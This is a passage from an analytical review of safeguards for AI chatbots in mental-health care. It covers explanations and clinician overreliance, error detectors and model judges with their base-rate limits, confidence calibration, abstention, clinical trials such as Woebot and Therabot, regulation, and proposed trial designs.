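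Theta's explanations were ordinary paragraphs. Palod and colleagues also tested the long reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned more for judging the answers correctly. Five groups of participants saw different explanations.

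| What came with the answer | Participants accepted a correct answer | Participants accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted far more correct answers than those who saw no explanation, but almost the same share of wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument fits that conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. But each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of four to seven points could easily be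 due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) nevertheless want to discourage people from asking models for their reasons at all. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to think like a person. If users also believe that it knows more than they do, they may adopt its judgement over their own. In one study they cite, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and decided that "the model must know something I don't".

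This is a plausible account of how a patient might come to trust a fluent wrong answer, but Lack and colleagues did not test it in an experiment of their own. They acknowledge that the effect depends on the reader. In a dermatology study they describe, explanations increased overreliance among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Explanations designed to expose mistakes

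Most of these experiments tested explanations that supported the model's answer. An explanation could instead make errors easier to see, for instance by exposing a contradiction. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to get right.

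Showing arguments for and against a model's answer could help even when its reasoning is consistent. For the patient who is saying goodbye on Friday, the case for high risk would mention her hopelessness and her goodbyes, and the case against would mention that she is looking for a flat, so the nurse would know what to ask her. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer correct ones than people who saw the full reasoning. This drawback matters in suicide prevention, where a well-written case against a correct alert could persuade a nurse to dismiss it. The method also depends on the model producing the right objection, and a model that consistently treats ibuprofen as safe with lithium may not mention lithium levels.

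The third approach is to make checking easy. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. Those who opened a source when Theta was wrong gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's links. A reply about lithium could print NICE's warning above the answer so that readers don't have to click. A quotation from a patient's own message is even easier to check, because the clinician already has the message.

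Doctors may also check more carefully if software shows them where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test, together with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both derived from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings and colours came without explanations, so this result supports directing attention to doubtful advice more than it supports giving reasons. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also make doctors more likely to accept it.

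All these designs rely on a reader who can still judge the evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) warns that psychologists could lose diagnostic skills if they routinely start from a model's suggestion. The evidence for this concern comes from other fields. In one study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of unassisted colonoscopies before they became used to AI assistance, and in 22% afterwards.

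### A test with mental-health clinicians

A better experiment would give psychiatrists, nurses and therapists the same advice from a current model and vary only what accompanies it. One group would see only the recommendation, and others would also see written reasons, quotations from the patient, arguments for and against, or the relevant guideline sentence. Another group would work without advice. Keeping the advice identical would avoid the main problem in the radiology study, where the format also changed how often GPT-4 was right.

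A study should measure how often clinicians accept dangerous advice as its main result, and separately count how often they reject correct warnings. It should use errors that models really make, at a realistic rate, because people may be more suspicious of a system that is wrong half the time, as in several of these experiments, than of one that has rarely been wrong.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of wrong recommendations without an explanation and 20% with a good one. Researchers would need about 290 decisions on wrong advice per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each group would have to make about 5,800 decisions in total, and somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

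Researchers could also use deletion tests to sort explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones, then compare how clinicians respond to each kind. If clinicians caught the same number of errors with both, developers could concentrate on showing evidence that is easy to check. If clinicians caught more errors with faithful explanations, merely plausible ones would be a poor substitute.

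## Whether confident errors can be detected automatically

Clinicians and patients often accept wrong answers even when an explanation comes with them, so software that finds the errors first would help. Hussain and colleagues tested this on mental-health replies and concluded that their classifier, which uses expert-designed questions, could support clinical decisions, but their results look much weaker after accounting for how rare errors are.

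### A test on mental-health replies

In Hussain and colleagues' data, 87 replies (1.97%) contained hallucinations, and 124 replies (3.68%) in a separate set had omissions. Three people from different groups (clinicians, administrators, patients and carers) labelled each reply, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

The main measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

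An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. For hallucinations, the classifier had a precision of 76.7% and a recall of 67.3%, which gives an F1 of 0.717. The table compares the classifier with other methods. The last row is a calculation for a program that flags every reply in a test set where half the replies contain errors.

| Method | Hallucinations: recall | Precision | F1 | Omissions: recall | Precision | F1 |
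|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (resampling) | 17.2% | 57.6% | 0.27 | 12.9% | 48.4% | 0.20 |
| SAC3 (resampling with rephrased questions) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 16.1% | 38.4% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 9.3% | 100% | 0.17 | 66.7% | 53.8% | 0.60 |
| Simple text statistics | 64.4% | 69.1% | 0.66 | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.53 |
| Classifier | 67.3% | 76.7% | 0.72 | 62.9% | 66.0% | 0.64 |
| Flagging every reply | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

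GPT-4o-mini raised no false alarms about hallucinations but found only about eight of the 87. It was right 55% of the time for both kinds of error, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier's reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half the test replies contained errors, although the paper says the scores were achieved "under this realistic imbalance", with errors as rare as in the full data. On a test where half the replies contain errors, flagging every reply gives an F1 of 0.67, slightly less than the classifier's score for hallucinations and more than its score for omissions. The classifier can partly distinguish hallucinations from sound replies, since it flagged 67% of the former and only about 20% of the latter. But it may rely largely on fairly superficial features, because a program that used only features such as length, punctuation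 and hedging words did nearly as well.

Comparing the newer judges' scores with the classifier's is unfair to the judges. GPT-5's F1 for hallucinations was only 0.15, but its figures are consistent with a test set in which about 4% of replies were hallucinations, and the classifier's F1 on such a set would be about 0.19. On the balanced set for omissions, GPT-5 scored 0.68 without examples and 0.70 with two, both better than the classifier.

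The results are also unstable because there were so few errors to learn from. The best combination in the detailed tables averaged 0.707 for hallucinations, with a standard deviation of 0.132 across five rounds of testing, each containing only about 17 hallucinations.

The classifier can also make confident errors. It caught two replies in which a chatbot claimed to be a mental-health professional. But when another reply told a distressed user to contact a friend, a relative or a "mental health professional (like me)", the classifier put the probability of a hallucination at 0.0005, too low for any sensible threshold to send the reply to a reviewer.

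### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose a service sends 10,000 replies, of which 197 contain a hallucination, the same rate as in Hussain and colleagues' data. A detector with 80% recall catches 158 and misses 39. If it also flags 5% of the 9,803 sound replies, it raises 490 false alarms. A reviewer therefore gets 648 flags, and only 24% of them are real. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × error rate) / [recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)]

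The next table applies it to the detectors that Hussain and colleagues tested, using false-alarm rates calculated from their published scores.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags per 10,000 replies | Real | Missed | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 80% | 5% | 648 | 158 | 39 | 24% |
| Classifier | 67% | 20% | 2,136 | 133 | 64 | 6% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 15% | 3.4% | 366 | 30 | 167 | 8% |

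The classifier's precision in detecting hallucinations falls from 77% on the test set to 6% in the service, because the test set had one sound reply for every hallucination and the service sends about 50. For omissions, the classifier would flag about a third of all sound replies, and 7% of the replies it flagged would contain a real omission.

The problem is smaller when errors are more common. If 6.5% of replies contained hallucinations, as Ni and colleagues found for one model, just over half of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct. When a model makes fewer errors, each flag is less likely to be correct, so a detector that is useful today may become a nuisance after the model is upgraded.

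### How far the labels can be trusted

Hussain and colleagues recruited 233 people to do the same task and compared their answers with the reference labels. They then excluded everyone with an F1 below 0.2, and the remaining 55 averaged 0.536. Licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.426, patients 0.623 and members of the general public 0.667.

Dropping the lowest scorers raises the average, but some of them scored zero only because their sample contained no errors. The groups were also small, with just nine licensed providers, so the differences between them may be due to chance. If professionals do match the labels less well than the public does, the labels may not reflect clinical judgement, and a classifier trained on them would learn the same bias.

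Hussain and colleagues call their classifier comparable to an individual annotator. Some annotators saw no errors at all, which suggests that errors were rare in the annotators' samples. If errors occurred at their natural rate of 1.97%, the classifier's F1 would be about 0.11, so the annotators who passed the filter may have been much better than the classifier.

Even senior clinicians can disagree about what a good reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four models on eight factors. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors, where 1 is perfect, and was worst for replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping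 the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores produces a label that may match none of their views, and a detector's accuracy is limited by the quality of its labels.

### Model judges on narrower questions

Clinicians agree with each other much more when they look for specified behaviours. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, gave six trained clinicians detailed criteria for how chatbots respond to suicide risk, such as whether they ask directly about suicidal thoughts and give a crisis line. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four model judges using the same criteria agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.77 to 0.82. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of at least 0.77 for a later version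 of the criteria.

This is the best result for model judges, but their recall for behaviour that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful was only 77% to 85%. For GPT-4o, the published counts imply a recall of about 80% against individual clinicians' ratings and a false-alarm rate of about 5%, so the hypothetical detector is realistic for failures that clinicians can define in advance. Most flags in this test were correct because 24% of the clinicians' ratings were in the most harmful category. If the error rate were 2%, only about a quarter of flags would be correct. All the authors work for Spring Health, the company that developed the test.

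Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, also had success with narrow questions. In a small test of 64 replies to users with psychosis, three LLM judges answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. The judges agreed with the human consensus at kappas of 0.56 to 0.75, compared with 0.80 between the two human raters. A majority vote of the three judges scored 0.74, no better than the best judge alone.

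Judges do far worse when they have to identify omissions unaided. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on patients' medical questions. In one of its two datasets, clinicians had found omissions that could matter for safety in 34% of 540 replies about young adults' mental health and pregnancy care.

The judges were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete reply as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on this dataset and at most 0.66 on a larger, general one. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all replies, about as many as if they picked replies at random.

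When a model judge and a clinician both rated a reply incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. For one reply about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician listed a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge listed one about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The strongest judge in the study was GPT-5 Mini, so larger models may do better. But giving the judges examples mostly led them to flag more replies, without improving their ability to tell good replies from bad ones.

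High recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) recognised at least 91.5% of the harmful counselling replies that experts identified, but its overall agreement with them was only fair, with kappas from 0.33 to 0.39. When most of the test replies are harmful, a judge can get figures like these by labelling nearly every reply harmful.

### Whether models are less confident when they are wrong

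A simpler way to detect errors would be to use the model's own stated confidence, if it were lower for wrong answers. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties, consisting of 655 licensing-exam items in three wordings each. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

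GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps in confidence between correct and incorrect answers, 64.4% against 59.0%, but its confidence varied so much from question to question that a cut-off would have withheld many correct answers. Weaker models tended to be more confident. The best models were strong in psychiatry, where GPT-4o answered 84.4% of questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.4%. The article's confidence figures pool all five specialties, so they don't show whether confidence was a better guide to errors in psychiatry.

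Newer models are better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical questions and then had each model rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They measured the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

To calculate the expected calibration error, the software sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence. It finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, then averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the group's share of all answers. Suppose a model gives 800 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives 200 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

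Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest error, 0.127. Calibration error also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The article doesn't discuss psychiatry separately.

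A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a filter based on confidence would treat all its answers alike. Calibration error also rises when a model is underconfident. Boie and colleagues equate an error of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. This doesn't follow, because a model that is always right but only 90% confident has the same error.

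The share of serious errors that come with high confidence matters most for patients. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that 88.4% of the worst-rated errors in explanations of scan reports came with high confidence, ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. These are older models, and there is little newer evidence of this kind, partly because only a minority of studies measure calibration, as *Large language models in healthcare* notes.

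### Whether models hold back when they should

A model can abstain without a confidence score if it can detect when the evidence is insufficient. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists had decided which notes contained enough information for a diagnosis. Although the prompt included an instruction to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most of the models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes lacked enough information. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it also abstained for nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient.

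The researchers also revealed the notes one section at a time, as a clinician would gather them. At the first step, without an instruction to ask questions, GPT-5.4 requested more information in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in over half. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made with enough information. The rates for insufficient notes are rough because few notes were insufficient and the psychiatrists agreed only moderately on which ones were (kappa 0.59).

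Newer models differ widely in how readily they diagnose. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 the same 200 descriptions of synthetic patients, most with some evidence hidden. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, they didn't all choose the same action. When the models had all the available evidence, Gemini diagnosed 92% of the patients, while Qwen still asked for more information on half of them. The cases came from general medicine, but models would probably differ similarly in psychiatry.

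The wording of the choices also affects whether models abstain, perhaps too much. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an explicit option to abstain changed models' behaviour more than removing a crucial detail from the question did. In *CLEAR* (2026), 17 models had to choose between a single wrong answer and a request for help, and on average they asked for help only 36% of the time. Developers should therefore give a model a clear way to abstain, but they can't assume that it will abstain for the right patients.

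### When an imperfect detector is worth using

A detector can save a reviewer a lot of work even if three out of four of its flags are wrong. A reviewer who reads 648 of 10,000 replies at random would come across about 13 hallucinations, compared with 158 in the 648 replies flagged by the hypothetical detector. Even Hussain and colleagues' classifier would make reviewing about three times as productive as random checks. Many services review no replies before patients see them, so any error they caught with a detector would be an improvement.

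The reviewer also has to recognise the error. If she spots 70% of the hallucinations in the flagged replies, the service stops about 110 of the 197 rather than 158. She may also grow used to dismissing flags, and her colleagues may read unflagged replies less carefully.

Timing also limits human review. A draft therapy note can wait for a reviewer, but a patient asking about ibuprofen in a live chat expects an answer within seconds. A flag could instead trigger an automatic step that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as adding advice to check with a pharmacist before taking anything. The service could then tolerate more false alarms than a human reviewer could.

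Before relying on a detector, a service should test it on replies where errors occur at their natural rate and have people label a random sample of the replies it didn't flag. Measuring a recall of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 real hallucinations, nearly three times as many as Hussain and colleagues had. At their error rate, finding that many would mean labelling about 12,500 replies.

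For notes and other text that can wait, a recall of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5% seem a reasonable minimum standard. If staff take two minutes to review each flagged reply, a detector that meets this standard would require about 22 hours of review per 10,000 replies, or eight minutes for each hallucination it catches. Hussain and colleagues' classifier would require 71 hours, or 32 minutes per hallucination caught. Few clinics would pay for that, particularly since it would still miss a third of the errors.

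A detector that misses one error in five is not good enough when it is the only safeguard against dangerous replies. For advice about medicines or suicide, a better standard would be a recall of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. None of the detectors described here has reached that level in a test with a natural error rate. If a service sent 10,000 replies a day at the same error rate, such a detector would flag 383 of them, about half correctly, and miss ten errors. Checking the flagged replies would take two full-time reviewers, compared with three for a detector that met only the lower standard.

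## Whether test results hold in real care

A detector that catches 95% of dangerous replies in a test may catch far fewer in a clinic, because real patients write differently from the people or models that wrote the test messages. Retrieval and explanations may also work less well in a clinic than in tests. Most of the evidence on all three safeguards comes from written cases, saved messages and simulated users.

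### What recent reviews found

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of general-purpose models. Researchers used vignettes (short written cases) or simulations in 37 of them and ran models on existing records in 22. Only seven were prospective, here meaning that people used a model live or the researchers collected new data. One of the seven was a simulated training exercise, so even a prospective study may not involve patients in care.

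The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for five of the six tasks they examined, including diagnosis, treatment advice and conversations with patients. They rated it as moderate for documentation, although none of the six documentation studies was prospective.

Results could be pooled only for screening and diagnosis, and only for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's average recall for problems such as depression, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk was 83%. But the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 2% to 100%. A clinic can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about how many of its own patients the model would miss.

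The review's criteria excluded retrieval systems and models with specialised training, so it doesn't evaluate retrieval as a whole. It still discusses two studies that gave models outside material, one on bipolar depression and one on psychiatric medication. Both had good results, but two studies are too few for a general conclusion.

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined retrieval across all of health care and found 157 studies.

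| What the researchers did | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the system only offline, outside any clinical workflow | 140 of 157 |
| Ran a prospective clinical study | 2 of 157 |
| Measured the search separately from the answer | 47 of 157 |
| Checked source support | 41 of 157 |
| Checked whether citations were correct | 12 of 157 |
| Formally assessed safety | 45 of 157 |
| Reported how well human raters agreed | 26 of the 94 that used them |
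| Took steps against bias in model judges | 15 of the 41 that used them |

Researchers who score only the final answer can't tell whether an error occurred because the system failed to retrieve the right passage or because the model failed to use it. The low figure for judge bias also matters because a model used as a judge may grade its own replies, as Qwen2.5-3B did in the four-model comparison. Only five of the 45 safety assessments were mainly about harmful content, crises or misuse.

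*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots. It reports that 15 used retrieval, though its table shows 14. Eleven studies relied partly on automatic text scores such as BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply. If the reference is "Ibuprofen is not safe with lithium", the reply "Ibuprofen is safe with lithium" gets a high score because all its words also appear in the reference.

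People rated the replies in 18 of the studies, but seven of those didn't report how many raters they used. The panel sizes listed in the review range from two to nine people. Only three studies mentioned possible harms, and none systematically tested its chatbot on high-risk situations. None was a registered randomised trial, though the review missed at least one trial that had appeared before its May 2025 search.

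### How tests differ from care

Balan and Gumpel (2025), in *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care*, found that 50 of 60 studies submitted standardised text to ChatGPT without involving participants. Such a test might ask whether someone on lithium can take ibuprofen. A real patient might mention lithium on Monday and ask only about a headache on Thursday, so the system would have to connect the two messages before it could apply the relevant guideline. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) reports substantial gaps in consistency and safety in recent tests, particularly when models had to follow up over several messages.

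Simulated patients allow longer conversations without putting anyone at risk. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, used artificial users and clinical experts to test a chatbot built on GPT-4o. This is a sensible first step, but a real teenager may give one-word answers, joke about dying or stop replying. A simulation includes such behaviour only if its designers thought of it.

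Studies with real people often leave out those at greatest risk. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots and found that five had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Excluding them protects participants, but the results then can't show how the chatbot would respond to a suicidal user.

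Results from tests in English may also fail to hold in other languages or countries. All 66 studies in Leung and colleagues' review were published in English, and most tested models in English. A classifier that detects "I don't want to be here any more" may miss the equivalent phrase in another language, and a correct American crisis number doesn't help someone in Nairobi. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a chatbot for Kenyan students whose developers used public conversation data without adapting it to Kenya.

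A model may also be out of date before a study of it appears. Kuhlmeier and colleagues published their test of GPT-4o in September 2026, more than two years after its release. Newer models usually make fewer errors, so old results may be too pessimistic, but an update can also introduce a new danger. In *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues describe Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that originally gave scripted replies. After an upgrade added generative AI, allegedly without the researchers' knowledge, Tessa gave users dieting content. The earlier safety evidence covered only the scripted version. Flathers and colleagues recommend reassessing such tools every quarter.

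### What a clean test can rule out

Since a good average can hide rare dangerous replies, researchers need to count those separately, but a count of zero is easy to misread. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true rate of harmful replies is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, 300 tests without a harmful reply are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a good estimate of this limit when there are more than about 30 tests.

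| Tests without a harmful reply | Highest compatible rate | Harmful replies per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, so 300 replies from repeated runs of the same 20 cases don't count as 300 tests. The limit also applies only to harms the reviewers looked for and could recognise.

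### Trials with real users

Woebot is an app that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 American adults to a version with generated replies or one with scripted replies (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*). Each person used the app for two weeks in late 2023.

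The generative version had several checks. One classifier checked messages for signs that users might harm themselves or others. It kept flagged messages from reaching the language model and offered helplines. Another classifier redirected off-topic messages. The prompt prohibited diagnoses and medical advice, and filters screened each generated reply before the user saw it. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, the system also retrieved answers from a library of Woebot's own material.

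The researchers recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the app. They also read all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnoses, advice, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. By the formula above, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.14% of replies. But replies to the same person may be alike, and if we count people instead, finding no failures among 81 users is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.6% of users.

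The definition of failure was also narrow, because it left out omissions and agreement with harmful beliefs. One reply that passed told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Users averaged 267 exchanges each, or about 21,600 in total, so roughly nine in ten probably contained no generated text. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Woebot Health funded the trial and employed all 15 authors.

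The Woebot trial compared generated replies with scripted ones, and both versions screened users' messages for concerning language. The trial therefore can't show what any one check contributed. Campellone and colleagues suggest a "dismantling study" to measure the effect of each check.

A larger trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers trained on CBT dialogues written or selected by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) describes how 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder were split into two groups. 106 used the chatbot and the rest were put on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. Some of these users would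 have improved without the chatbot, so its own effect is smaller.

Therabot had a classifier for crisis messages, and clinicians supervised all its responses. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that staff had to step in 13 times to correct problems such as inappropriate medical advice. If each case involved a different person, about one user in eight was affected. The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. It is good evidence that a closely supervised chatbot can help people, but it can't show how safe Therabot would be without supervision.

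Of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, only the Woebot and Therabot studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what counted as an adverse event for a chatbot. The reviewers write that layered designs seemed to outperform simpler ones consistently. This is plausible but hard to establish, because most of the studies didn't look for harm systematically and the products differed in many other ways.

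The trial that comes closest to isolating one layer is from Limbic, a company that makes AI tools for therapy. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) tested software that adds clinical reasoning to a language model. According to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, the trial randomly assigned 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to one text session with a model alone, the same model with the added layer, or a human therapist. Limbic says the model with the layer scored 43% higher than general-purpose models on a standard scale of therapy skill.

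This comparison isolates the effect of the layer much better than the Woebot one, because the model stayed the same and only the layer changed. But a session with excellent technique can still include a dangerous sentence. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (2026) warns against confusing conversational skill with clinical benefit. A single session is also too short to show lasting benefit or harm that develops slowly.

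In another trial, people who used Limbic's app had 2.4 times as many sessions as people with a PDF workbook, and symptoms fell by a similar amount in both groups. Limbic's *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* presents this result as proof that such an app can be safe with the right safeguards. Average symptoms can't establish safety, because a few people could have been harmed while the average improved.

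Other studies also tested whole products. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with assessments alone in 185 adults. In *Harnessing large language models in virtual CBT for university students' academic anxiety* (2026), the system stopped automated treatment when a student mentioned suicidal thoughts, and supervisors could step in at any time. Any benefit could have come from the therapy, the safety rules or the supervisors.

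*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026) reports on a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and nobody met the criteria for outreach. The pilot shows that staff can keep up with a small number of alerts. But it excluded people at higher risk, so it couldn't test what happens when an alert is a real emergency.

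None of these trials switches retrieval or a safety check on and off and then counts harmful replies.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for procedures and seldom for evidence that a particular safeguard reduces harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, at its November 2025 meeting on mental-health devices, emphasised safety monitoring after release, definitions of adverse events specific to AI, and ways to bring in a person during a crisis. These recommendations would fill some of the gaps in the trials, but the committee can only advise the FDA.

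Several US states have passed their own laws. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, but still lets therapists use AI for administrative work. California's Senate Bill 243 (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. As passed, it also requires them to report the number of referrals each year from July 2027. That number leaves out users whose suicidal messages the software missed, so a company with a poor detector could report few referrals and appear to have few users in crisis.

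The European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include some health-care tools. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which probably include therapy apps sold as medical devices.

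### A trial that could answer the question

Researchers could randomly assign users of one chatbot to four versions: the model alone, the model with retrieval, the model with a check on every reply, and the model with both. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026) similarly proposes comparing group therapy with and without a chatbot. All four versions would need a fixed crisis message and a clinician on call, because withholding them would be unethical. The trial would therefore measure what retrieval and checking add to basic crisis protection.

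The main result would be the share of users who receive at least one dangerous reply within three months. Before the trial, clinicians would define dangerous replies to include false advice, omissions and agreement with delusions. They would then read every conversation that software flagged and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which version each user had. They would also count the good replies that the check blocked.

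Suppose 4% of people using the model alone receive a dangerous reply, each safeguard halves that rate, and the two together reduce it to 1%. Researchers would need about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting each safeguard's effect, roughly 15 times as many as in the Therabot trial. If they studied a serious injury that affects one user in 10,000, they would need nearly half a million people with a safeguard and as many without it. Companies and health services would have to track such rare injuries after release, using a shared definition of an adverse event.

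The participants should include clinic patients with bipolar disorder, psychosis and recent suicidal thoughts, as well as people who write in languages other than English. Explanations would need a separate trial with clinicians.

The developer would have to keep the same model throughout the trial. With participants' consent, researchers could save the conversations and run them through each later model before patients use it. This could reveal within days that an update had brought back a dangerous answer about lithium, though it wouldn't show how patients would have responded to the new replies.
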